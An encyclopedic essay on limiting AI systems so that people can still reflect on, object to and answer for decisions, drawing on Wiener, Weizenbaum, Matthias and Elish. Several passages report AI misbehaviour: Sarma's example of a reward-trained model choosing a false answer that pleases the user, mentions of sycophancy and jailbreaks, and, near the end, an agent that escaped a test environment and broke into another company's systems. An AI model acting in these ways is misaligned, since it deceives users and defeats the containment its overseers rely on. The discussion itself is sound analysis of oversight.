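# Bounded AI systems and human reflection, objection and responsibility

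## What it means to limit an AI system for the sake of human judgement

A bounded artificial intelligence (AI) system is one whose designers or owners deliberately restrict its tasks, authority to act, operating conditions, optimisation or pace. Most such restrictions are meant to improve safety or security or to control cost. Some philosophers and engineers also defend them because they think people should remain able to think a decision over, refuse it and answer for it. They argue that a system without limits can take those abilities away even while it performs well by its own measure. Critics reply that such limits slow technical and economic progress. The dispute predates most of the technology, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel argued over a version of it in the journal *Science* in 1960.

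### Models, agents and measures

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a prediction, a classification or a piece of text. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) that such a program is often learned automatically from data. An AI system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human oversight. It may create files, act on the web or hand tasks to other agents.

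Many limits apply to the system around the model, so a bounded system can still use a strong model. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without its user's involvement, from capability, how well it scores on tests. An office can buy the most capable model on the market and allow it only to display text.

Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest on a stated measure. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a simple case, programs that play checkers. The programmer gives numerical weights to pieces won or lost, mobility and command of the board, and the program plays the move with the highest total. That total is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the programmer's real goal, winning. It works well for most of the game. Near the end, when few pieces are left and the main problem is to move into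 position, the old weights fit badly. Wiener reported that the machines became clumsy at finishing off an opponent they had already beaten.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list it among several reasons why having a human overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Another is anchoring, in which people agree with a system more readily when they see its answer before forming their own.

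### Five kinds of limit

A limit on tasks defines what the system is for. For example, a program that reads handwritten postcodes has no part in choosing which letters to deliver.

A limit on authority restricts what the system may do with its results. For example, an agent might be able to draft a payment but not send it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" to mean everything within an agent's reach: its tools, its permissions and the other systems it can contact. Security engineers try to keep that space small by following the principle of least privilege, which allows an agent only the access its task requires. Authority also depends on how often the agent must pause for approval. *Defining AI Agents* includes a scale from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Proposals for "tool AI" would keep systems near the lower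 end.

A familiar example of limits on place and conditions is a driverless shuttle that runs only on one campus and only in dry weather. The software equivalent is a sandbox, a closed environment that contains an agent's mistakes.

Limits on optimisation are less familiar. Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. An instruction to stop once the warehouse was filled to a given level would have limited the optimisation without changing the factory's task, its machines or its authority over them.

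A limit on pace could also have saved the bottle owner, such as a rule that the factory halts each month until someone has looked at the sales figures. Pace limits delay the effect of a system's output, or slow the outputs to a rate that people can follow. They do little good unless someone can use the time, which is why Casper and colleagues list interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent while it runs, as a principle separate from human oversight.

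These limits vary independently, and each comes in degrees. For example, an agent in a sandbox may optimise as hard as its computing power allows, and a slow system may have complete authority. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as continuous and many-sided, depending on how far a system directs itself, how well it can operate without help, and where people deploy it. Readers therefore learn little from the word "limited" unless they also know which limit applies and how tight it is.

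### Reflection, objection and responsibility

Reflection is a person's own weighing of a decision, which includes checking for errors but also asking whether the aim is right. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) ask what purpose human understanding would still serve if an AI could produce and verify results more reliably than any person. They answer, in part, that people would still need to reconsider their goals and work out what they want. Their argument is conceptual and relies on two hypothetical cases, but it shows why greater machine accuracy would not by itself remove the need for human reflection.

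Objection is an effective refusal or challenge by the person who operates a system or the person its decision affects. A complaint that changes nothing does not count. People are responsible for a decision when they had enough knowledge and control to be rightly blamed, praised or asked to give reasons for it. Accountability is the arrangement built around responsibility, under which a named person or body must explain a decision and put harm right. According to Zhu and colleagues, accountability requires understanding that suits the role, access to the evidence, authority to decide and a chance to respond.

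A person can have one of the three capacities without another. A clerk who handles benefit claims may see that the software has counted a one-off payment as monthly income, but find no way on her screen to correct it. She can reflect but cannot object. If she has a reject button but must get through three hundred files a day, she can refuse any decision but has no time to find out which ones she should refuse. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who confirm so many prompts that they stop attending to what they confirm.

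Responsibility can fall on the wrong person or be wrongly avoided. If the clerk's name is on a letter whose content she could not change, she takes the blame for something she did not control. Her managers cannot plead ignorance of software they chose to buy. Zhu and colleagues point out that a lack of understanding does not necessarily excuse an organisation that had a duty to acquire it. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person can fairly answer for a harm.

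### A benefits office in four versions

The clerk's office makes a useful test case, because it can use much the same model with very different authority.

In version (a) the system summarises each file and the clerk decides. In version (b) it recommends an outcome, which the clerk approves, changes or rejects. In version (c) it decides, but a claimant can appeal to a person, and existing payments continue until the appeal is over. In version (d) it decides and stops the payment at once, so a claimant who disagrees must argue the case without the money.

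| Version | Reflection | Objection | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) summarises | Intact, but on material the system selected | Clerk and claimant | Clerk and office |
| (b) recommends | Possible if the clerk has the file and the time | Clerk and claimant | Clerk in name; in substance only if she could really check |
| (c) decides, subject to appeal | Only in cases that someone appeals | Claimant, before the loss | Office and designers; the appeal body for cases it hears |
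| (d) decides and stops payment | None before the harm | Claimant, after the loss | Office and designers, with no individual who weighed the case |

The summarising version leaves all three capacities in place, but it still affects what the clerk thinks about. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), which examines the Canadian government's register of its AI systems, mentions one that highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to employ temporary foreign workers. It argues that such systems shift an officer's discretion from interpreting a case to verifying an interpretation. This is a plausible worry more than a finding, because a register records which systems a department runs, not how its officers behave.

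When an AI system only recommends, the person who makes the decision may still have little real control. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, draws on older research to argue that coding a rule into software shifts discretion from front-line officials to the people who design the system. An official could once soften a rule for a particular family, but softening a coded rule requires someone to redesign the system. Dedyaev also cites Green's 2022 survey of forty-one policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, which concluded that such oversight often gives no meaningful control and that a reviewer may end up legitimising the output. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) adds that discretion may move to where the public is less able to see it, which weakens accountability.

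The step from (c) to (d) may matter more than any other, although it changes only the timing of a payment. Dedyaev classifies welfare systems by who bears the cost when the software wrongly flags someone. The state bears it if payments continue during an appeal, and the claimant does if they stop. He regards an effective appeal procedure as the only built-in way for a system that has drifted towards control to return to support, because it makes the agency bear part of the cost of its own errors.

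An office can also move down the table without changing its software. If nobody left there can tell a bad recommendation from a good one, an office that is (b) on paper becomes close to (d). In a fictional scenario written for survey respondents, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes a welfare agency that has laid off so many officials that those who remain can barely review or correct the AI's decisions.

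### Three claims and what could test them

The case for limits is that a well-placed restriction gives people the time, knowledge and authority they need to reflect, object and take responsibility. This is largely a claim about behaviour, so researchers can test it in controlled experiments that compare people working with and without a given limit. They can also observe working offices to see whether the effect persists under a normal caseload. The claim could well prove false. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI erodes the skills an overseer needs, and if they are right, a limit that only adds a reviewer at the end does little to preserve them.

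The critique of optimisation holds that a system that pursues a measure without grasping its purpose will produce results that nobody intended and for which nobody is responsible. Dedyaev attributes the unintended results in welfare to political pressure, which favours what is easy to count within a budget cycle, such as money saved and violations detected, over a crisis that never happened. Formal models can establish when pursuing a proxy harder damages the real aim. Assessing the claim that nobody is responsible takes philosophical argument about what responsibility requires, as well as inquiries and court records that show whether anyone was held to account. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* reports experiments that vary an AI's autonomy and study how people assign causality. Such experiments are informative about public judgement, though people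 may blame the wrong party.

One objection is that such limits slow progress too much. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, and governments face a similar trade-off when they believe other countries are not taking comparable measures. In the benefits office, each extra check may leave a family waiting longer for money. The objection also has a moral side. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". Against the objection, Casper and colleagues observe that doubts about the reliability of agents are holding back adoption, so some limits might speed it up. Only economic evidence can settle whether the benefits of a limit outweigh its drawbacks, and that evidence must include the errors the limit prevents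 as well as the delay it causes.

### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

In an article that grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, Wiener disputed the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and so remains open to correction at any time. He cited the checkers program, which could beat its author after ten to twenty hours of training. He granted that people may in principle come to understand whatever a machine does, but argued that they might do so only after it had finished, so that human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

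Wiener also thought an off switch was not enough, because operators who lack information do not know when to press it. Control depends on feedback, and he compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. If people cannot intervene in time, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

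Samuel, who had written a checkers program of this kind at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote, "A machine is not a genie", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

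Samuel and Wiener were partly answering different questions. Samuel asked where a machine's aims come from, and Wiener asked whether people can correct the machine in time. The bottle factory has no will of its own, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. Samuel also gave some support to Wiener's point about speed. Burck (1964) reported in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel attributed his defeats at checkers to the computer's memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years.

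Samuel had the stronger argument about responsibility, at least for the machines of his day. If a machine's intentions are its programmer's, nobody can shift responsibility to the computer. He still held this view two decades later, when he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and accused those who shared them of "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981). Wiener would hardly have disputed that the failings were human, since he said in an interview, U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". But Samuel's argument assumes that a programmer specified the rules in advance. It is harder to apply to a model that learned its rules from data, or to agents that, as Mitchell and colleagues describe them, generate intermediate steps faster than their users can meaningfully review.

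Others soon extended the dispute from machines to institutions. Burck summarised another article in *Science*, by David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, who feared that a computer's neat, unhesitating conclusions would help people to escape responsibility. Burck thought the warning worth hearing but one-sided, since it rested on extrapolation rather than experience. He added that business had its own protection, because a company that abdicated its judgement to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. Even if competition does protect companies in this way, it does not protect the benefits office, whose claimants have no rival office to go to.

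## Philosophical arguments: can optimisation replace judgement?

Wiener feared that people would notice a machine's mistake too late to correct it. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked whether there are decisions people should not hand to a machine, even one that performs well. The critique of optimisation depends on the answer, because it assumes that pursuing a measure leaves out something a person would have supplied.

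### Weizenbaum on calculation and judgement

Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* is subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*. Calculation, in his sense, means applying fixed rules to stated inputs to get an answer. Judgement means weighing things that have no common unit, and it can involve finding fault with the question as well as answering it. The benefits clerk calculates when she checks whether a family's income is above the limit, and uses judgement when she decides that the family has probably misread the form and that the office should telephone them first.

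John McCarthy, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, read Weizenbaum's book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), Weizenbaum denied this and quoted his own statement that he saw no way "to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer might reach in principle. He made the narrower claim that a computer would learn about the world from experiences unlike a person's, so its intelligence would remain alien to human intelligence in some human affairs.

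Weizenbaum also made the moral claim that people ought not to give some tasks to computers, even if computers can do them. The University of St Andrews' lecture summary *What computers shouldn't do* lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among his examples. Psychotherapy concerned him personally because he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist's side of a conversation, and was disturbed by how much other people read into it.

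Weizenbaum objected to machine therapy even if it worked. He wrote that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. He feared that a patient treated by a program would come to see himself as "a mere object", and that the practice would spread a damaging picture of human beings.

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, summarised the book's argument in three steps in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976). First, it is wrong to cause others to treat people as less than whole persons. Second, computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore any experience that language cannot describe. Therefore, it is wrong to use computers for tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them. Buchanan pointed out that the first premise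 is hard to apply, since people sometimes want anonymity, as when they vote. A claimant might likewise prefer software that cannot detect her accent.

### McCarthy's reply

According to Weizenbaum's answer to a draft of McCarthy's review, "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy agreed that computers should not do what nobody should do, but could see no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. In his *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976), McCarthy further argued that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, it does not cure anybody, and using the word "cure" needs no apology. Similarly, he argued that when computer models give wrong answers because someone built wrong assumptions into them, the assumptions are to blame rather than rationality.

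This reply is good but incomplete. Researchers testing machine therapy could ask patients how they see themselves as well as whether their symptoms have gone, and McCarthy assumed that any such program would undergo the usual medical tests for efficacy and side effects. But someone has to use judgement to recognise that patients' views of themselves matter before anyone can measure them. A trial would also fail to detect the cultural harm that Weizenbaum feared, because a change in how everybody thinks about human beings would affect treated and untreated patients alike.

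McCarthy denied that unusual experience prevents understanding. He cited deafblind people, who arrive at a view of the world surprisingly similar to other people's. The example shows that a mind can understand the world with far less sensory input than usual. It is weaker evidence about computers, because deafblind people still have human bodies and grow up among other people.

McCarthy's argument was stronger when he asked who would decide. Weizenbaum had condemned some research as obscene, and McCarthy wanted a definition so that a "poor AI graduate student" would know how to avoid the offence. He suspected that a vague moral test would help people who wanted the power to approve or block scientific work. Weizenbaum replied that nobody needs experts to tell them what is right. Buchanan wrote of another person's conscience that "we do not necessarily feel safer knowing it has been consulted".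 Weizenbaum relied on private conviction alone, but a society that wants to keep some tasks from computers needs a public way of choosing them.

### Who chooses the ends?

This dispute rests on an older one about what reason is for. According to an Oxford University Press blog post on AI and values (2015), David Hume thought that beliefs should fit the world, so evidence can show them to be mistaken, but that desires are beyond rational criticism. On this view, desires set our ends and reason finds the means to them. Immanuel Kant thought that reason also judges ends, and can conclude that an aim is wrong even when the means to it are effective.

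The philosopher Sasha Mudd applies the contrast to AI in an October 2026 essay for *Aeon*. Mudd argues that defining intelligence as optimisation adopts Hume's picture without arguing for it. The definition takes the goal as given, so it draws attention away from the people who chose the goal. In a column for *Prospect*, Mudd warns more generally against a "merely instrumental view of intelligence", in which getting an answer quickly makes the work of learning seem pointless.

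The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* retells Weizenbaum's example of reasoning confined to means. Scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative. They offered another way to fight the war without questioning its purpose.

In the benefits office, somebody decided that the software should minimise overpayments. A better optimiser will find more of them, but it will not flag families who receive too little unless somebody has included underpayment in the measure. A language model can write a competent essay on whether minimising overpayments is a good aim, so it would be rash to say that machines can never discuss ends. Mudd's point about concealment still holds, and it does not depend on accepting Kant's view. If Hume was right that reason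 cannot correct a desire, it matters even more whose desire the system serves.

### Neutrality that blocks objection

The people a system affects can also fail to notice that its ends were chosen. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter on Church teaching), Leo XIV (2026) makes this point as part of a wider argument about AI. He accepts that AI systems often surpass people in speed and computation, but holds that they only imitate some functions of human intelligence and have no body, no experience of love or work, and no moral conscience (paragraph 99). He adds that users may overlook the cultural assumptions of a system's designers because its answers look objective (paragraph 100).

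In paragraphs 102 and 103, the pope discusses decisions about jobs, credit, public services and reputation. He writes that if an algorithm selects who is worthy and nobody bears responsibility for the selection, exclusion acquires a "veneer of neutrality and objectivity" that makes it difficult to object. If a clerk accuses a claimant of hiding income, she can ask what made the clerk think so, but if she learns only that her file scored 0.82 for risk, she has nothing to contradict. In paragraph 104, the pope adds that the neutrality is false, because every tool embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise.

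As remedies, the pope proposes that designers, developers and users each have clearly defined responsibility, and that people be able to identify who must justify a decision, monitor it and repair any harm. He says slower adoption may at times be right, calling it "an exercise of responsible care for the human family" and denying that it opposes progress. In paragraph 107, he warns that giving AI better morals is not enough if a few people decide what those morals are. He asks for open discussion of the ethical frameworks and for politics capable of slowing things down.

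The encyclical offers little argument for its claim that machines understand nothing, and its account of human dignity is theological. The point about objection doesn't depend on either, because a system that understood the claimant perfectly but gave no reasons would be just as hard to challenge. However, officials hid behind rules and forms long before computers, so the difficulty may come more from unexplained decisions than from AI. The discussion of pace in paragraph 106 gives no method for weighing the benefits of caution against the harm to people who wait longer for a useful service.

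### Sarma's proof that optimisers cannot follow norms

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) tries to prove that today's language models cannot be governed by norms, however capable they become. Its argument is more formal than Weizenbaum's but shares his idea that some values have no common unit.

Sarma distinguishes rules from norms. A rule such as "do not output X" names what it forbids, whereas a norm, such as the duty not to assert things without good evidence, also covers situations that nobody foresaw. A system governed by norms must therefore detect when it is about to break one in unfamiliar circumstances. Sarma argues that the part that detects this cannot work by reasoning, because it would then rely on the faculties it was meant to check and would need a second monitor, which would need a third, and so on. Only an alarm that interrupts without reasoning ends this regress,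 much as pain makes a person pull a hand off a hot stove before thinking about it.

Two conditions follow, and Sarma holds that each is necessary and that together they are sufficient. Incommensurability means the system treats certain boundaries as absolute and never trades them for other goods. Apophatic responsiveness means the system stops before crossing such a boundary, even if continuing has the highest expected value.

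The conflict comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat models. People rank a model's answers. A second model learns to predict those rankings and gives any answer a single number, the reward. Engineers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher rewards. The training method can improve only one quantity at a time, so the reward has to combine accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety.

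Suppose, in Sarma's example, that accuracy contributes 100 points and user satisfaction 10. An honest answer scores 110. A false answer loses the 100 points for accuracy, but if it raises satisfaction by 101, it scores 111 and the system chooses it. Sarma writes that "the boundary yields to the math". On this account, the system cannot stop either, because it registers a broken norm only as a low-scoring option and moves on to a better one. Sarma interprets three familiar faults as symptoms of this: models flatter their users, give reasons that did not produce their conclusions, and continue confidently when they have no evidence.

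If the machine cannot uphold norms, its human checkers must uphold all of them. But AI produces work quickly, so managers raise quotas and cut the time for each check. A doctor who once asked whether a diagnosis was justified now looks for the expected features and format, and tries to clear the queue. As the output looks more authoritative, checkers relax, and managers, seeing work flow smoothly, raise quotas again. Sarma calls this the Convergence Crisis, and thinks organisations can avoid it by giving checkers time and authority and keeping the junior jobs in which people learn to judge.

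### Testing the proof

The proof covers systems in which maximising an objective determines every internal step. Samuel's checkers program comes close, since it chose the move with the highest total. A deployed language model is a doubtful case, because reward maximisation describes its training, and afterwards its weights are normally fixed. For each new piece of text, the model computes the probability of every possible continuation, and the software picks one. The most probable continuation need not be the one a reward model would score highest, and in ordinary use the system uses no reward score. Sarma's description better fits the systems that generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score.

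Sarma accepts a similar distinction for human beings. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet Sarma describes the brain mechanisms it produced as "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers", meaning that they carry out evolved behaviours without aiming at reproductive success. A trained model might likewise act on dispositions that reward shaped during training, without pursuing reward. Sarma cites jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it normally refuses, as evidence that refusals are only weighted preferences. But a model with a firm boundary drawn in the wrong place could also be jailbroken. The definition of optimisation cannot settle which explanation is correct, so researchers would have to examine particular models.

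The arithmetic also tacitly assumes that satisfaction can rise by 101 points. If satisfaction can only range from 0 to 10 while accuracy is worth 100, every accurate answer scores at least 100 and every inaccurate one at most 10, so the single score always puts accuracy first. Risk weakens this result, because raising the chance of error by 5 percentage points lowers the expected score by only 5 points, and the system will accept that for 6 more points of satisfaction. People make such trades too. A doctor who would never knowingly harm a patient still prescribes drugs with rare side effects, because refusing all risk would mean prescribing nothing.

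Designers can avoid a common scale by ranking options the way a dictionary orders words. The more accurate option always ranks higher, and satisfaction decides only between options that are equally accurate. Sarma replies that such a system must at some point stop improving accuracy and turn to satisfaction, and that this point shows how much satisfaction accuracy is worth. That is true of designs that settle for "accurate enough", although even there accuracy is worth any loss of satisfaction below the threshold and none above it. In the strict ordering, no gain in satisfaction makes up for any loss of accuracy.

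No single numerical score can reproduce the strict ordering when both quantities vary continuously, which is a standard result in economics. Each level of accuracy would need its own separate interval of scores. Each interval would contain a fraction, but there are more levels of accuracy than fractions. A strict priority is therefore a clear example of the incommensurability that Sarma wants. But ordinary training needs a single score, so designers usually have to impose the priority afterwards, for instance by discarding every answer that fails an accuracy test before choosing among the rest.

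Sarma would not count that test, because a filter outside the model is "external management, not internal governance". Yet Sarma says the paper defines the necessary mechanism by what it does and leaves open how to build it. A filter that halts the system whenever an answer fails the test, whatever the answer's score, seems to meet that definition. Sarma's better argument is that a filter catches only the violations its designers listed. This is true of a list of banned phrases, but less clearly true of a filter trained on examples, which may recognise new cases, though unreliably. For a benefits office, it hardly matters where the stop is, because a family whose payment continues can still buy food whether a separate program or a clerk blocked the cancellation.

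People may not meet the standard either. Sarma contrasts an autopilot that carries on smoothly through contradictory readings with a pilot who senses that something is wrong. But manufacturers build airliner autopilots to disconnect when airspeed readings disagree. One did so on Air France flight 447 in 2009, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. People also flatter, rationalise and bluff. Sarma answers that they keep the capacity to stop even when they fail to use it. But Sarma concedes that no outside observation can establish that this capacity is present, and takes characteristic failures as evidence that a machine lacks it without drawing the same conclusion from the same failures in people.

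The proof therefore does not establish that AI systems cannot respect limits. The forecast about people who check machine output does not depend on the proof, because short deadlines would wear down a reviewer whether or not the machine had norms of its own. Experiments on these reviewers can test the forecast directly.

### Correct proofs and human understanding

Mathematics is a useful test because an AI's answer there can be correct beyond dispute. AI systems now produce correct proofs of major theorems. Yet on 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* reports that AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems a week earlier (Howlett, 2026).

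The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems. According to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 第一财经, they object that AI companies treat solved problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians value them as a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for it. The proxy used to work because a solution usually brought a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn it, sometimes over decades. The signatories also object that companies have rushed out some solutions without leaving time to write them up properly, extract what is new and credit earlier work. They worry about training too, since teachers set problems partly to develop the abilities students need for research.

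A failed attempt can have the same value. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of eleven. He wrote down the cubes, took the differences between neighbours, then the differences of those differences, and eventually found a general pattern. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 give a constant 6 after three rounds, and nth powers give the constant n!, the product of the whole numbers up to n, after n rounds. He did not prove the theorem, but he says he learned a lot. Although Gowers declined to sign the declaration, his example shows that counting only solved problems would leave out what he learned.

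Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding of mathematics". A company that wants to show what its model can do has a different goal, and a correct proof can achieve that goal while leaving mathematicians with work to do.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is what matters but denies that AI threatens it. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is thousands of pages long, more than any one of them can fully absorb. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and he does not think this is necessarily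 a defect.

Nguyen's reply is most convincing when specialists have time to study one important proof together. In it, Nguyen says little about what happens when proofs arrive faster than specialists can read them. The declaration's complaint about haste concerns that situation, and limiting the pace would address it without weakening the models.

### Is human judgement idealised?

Critics of Weizenbaum saw early on that defending human judgement can lead to overrating people. Buchanan wrote that Weizenbaum's position, pushed to an extreme, makes "even the worst human decision makers" better qualified for social decisions than the best program. Weizenbaum knew that people often fall short. He described surgeons who, after years of seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way, including themselves. The benefits clerk, too, may be tired, prejudiced or afraid of her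 manager.

The objection is strong. Anyone who wants a human to decide each case should be able to justify that to a claimant whom a careless clerk wrongly refused and the software would have paid. A fair test compares the decisions of actual clerks and actual software on the same files, and in some offices the software's will be better. Clerks make different mistakes from one another, so a claimant may fare better with another clerk, whereas a fault in shared software affects every similar file. But engineers who find such a fault can correct it everywhere at once, and managers cannot do that with clerks' prejudices.

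Comparing error rates settles only part of the dispute, because critics of optimisation tend to conflate the claim that machines lack understanding with the claim that using them erodes people's responsibility. Philosophers still contest the first claim. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), for example, reports that Hui draws on Kant to dispute that larger datasets automatically make machines more knowing. The second claim can be true even if machines understand a great deal. A clerk who has thirty seconds for each file cannot answer for the outcome, even if the system that recommended it understands the case well. But an accountant who uses a pocket calculator, which understands nothing, remains fully responsible for the accounts.

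Buchanan's review already treated responsibility as a practical matter. He wrote that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and "maintains an ability and willingness to override the programs". He wanted computer scientists to work out how a program could give a manager enough information about its reasoning and limitations for the manager to accept responsibility for its output. A designer can work on that problem without first deciding whether the program understands anything.

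## Philosophical arguments: who can answer for a machine's decision, and who can refuse it

Many people who work with AI systems lack the understanding that Buchanan asked of managers. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can rightly answer for a decision that nobody understood or controlled. Other writers worry more about power than blame, because rulers and firms have always depended on people who could refuse to carry out a decision.

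### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the problem its name. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it does in a particular case.
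3. Nobody else has that knowledge and control either.
4. Therefore, when such a machine does harm, society must either blame people for something they could not control, which is unjust, or accept that nobody is responsible.

Ordinary machines avoid the problem because an operating manual passes control from the maker to the user. The manual can be unwritten, as with a candle. Everyone knows what a candle does, so a person who burns down a house with one is responsible for the fire. The manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

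A machine that learns in use has no such manual. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but cannot predict what the lift will do on a given morning. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable. Matthias adds that knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly does not settle who should answer for the others.

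The second premise only partly fits today's AI. Developers normally fix a language model's weights before release, so they can test the same model that their customers will use, which the maker of the adaptive lift could not do. But nobody can find out what the model has learned simply by reading its weights, and AI agents meet situations that no tester tried.

Predicting a particular error also differs from foreseeing errors of that kind. Matthias describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. They cannot know which healthy patient will get a false diagnosis, but they chose the balance and can defend it. Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a risky machine without a warning, but treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular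 failure. A family that has lost its benefits might not care much about this distinction, provided it can question whoever chose the balance between the two kinds of error.

Matthias considers having a human expert check each diagnosis but rejects the idea, because the system is meant for places that have no expert. The benefits office has clerks, so if it dismisses them and lets the software decide, the office itself has caused the lack of experts. Matthias also assumes that society cannot do without learning machines, and so must choose between giving them up and living with the responsibility gap. A third option is to limit the machine's role, so that the office uses it to summarise files and leaves the decisions to people.

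In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) blame some of the confusion on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can give itself moral law. When a company attributes a failure to its system's autonomy, it draws attention away from the people who set the permissions and approved the release.

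An incident from July 2026 shows how much those people can decide without directing each step. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, recounts how an AI agent escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in roughly 17,600 actions over several days. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploitation, had reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed. OpenAI can be asked about all three choices, even though nobody chose the agent's individual actions.

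### The moral crumple zone

Someone may be blamed when an automated system fails, even if nobody deserves it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the people who operate these systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

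One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error.

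Elish also looks at Air France flight 447, whose pilots stalled the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, and it counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. By that definition the autopilot had not failed, so the failure could only be attributed to the pilots.

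Matthias asks who deserves blame and Elish asks who receives it, so both can be right about the same accident. Elish's evidence is a few famous accidents and their coverage, mostly in the American press, which shows that the pattern occurs but not how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer rather than the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators may therefore be safer from unfair blame when investigators examine an accident before the press reports it.

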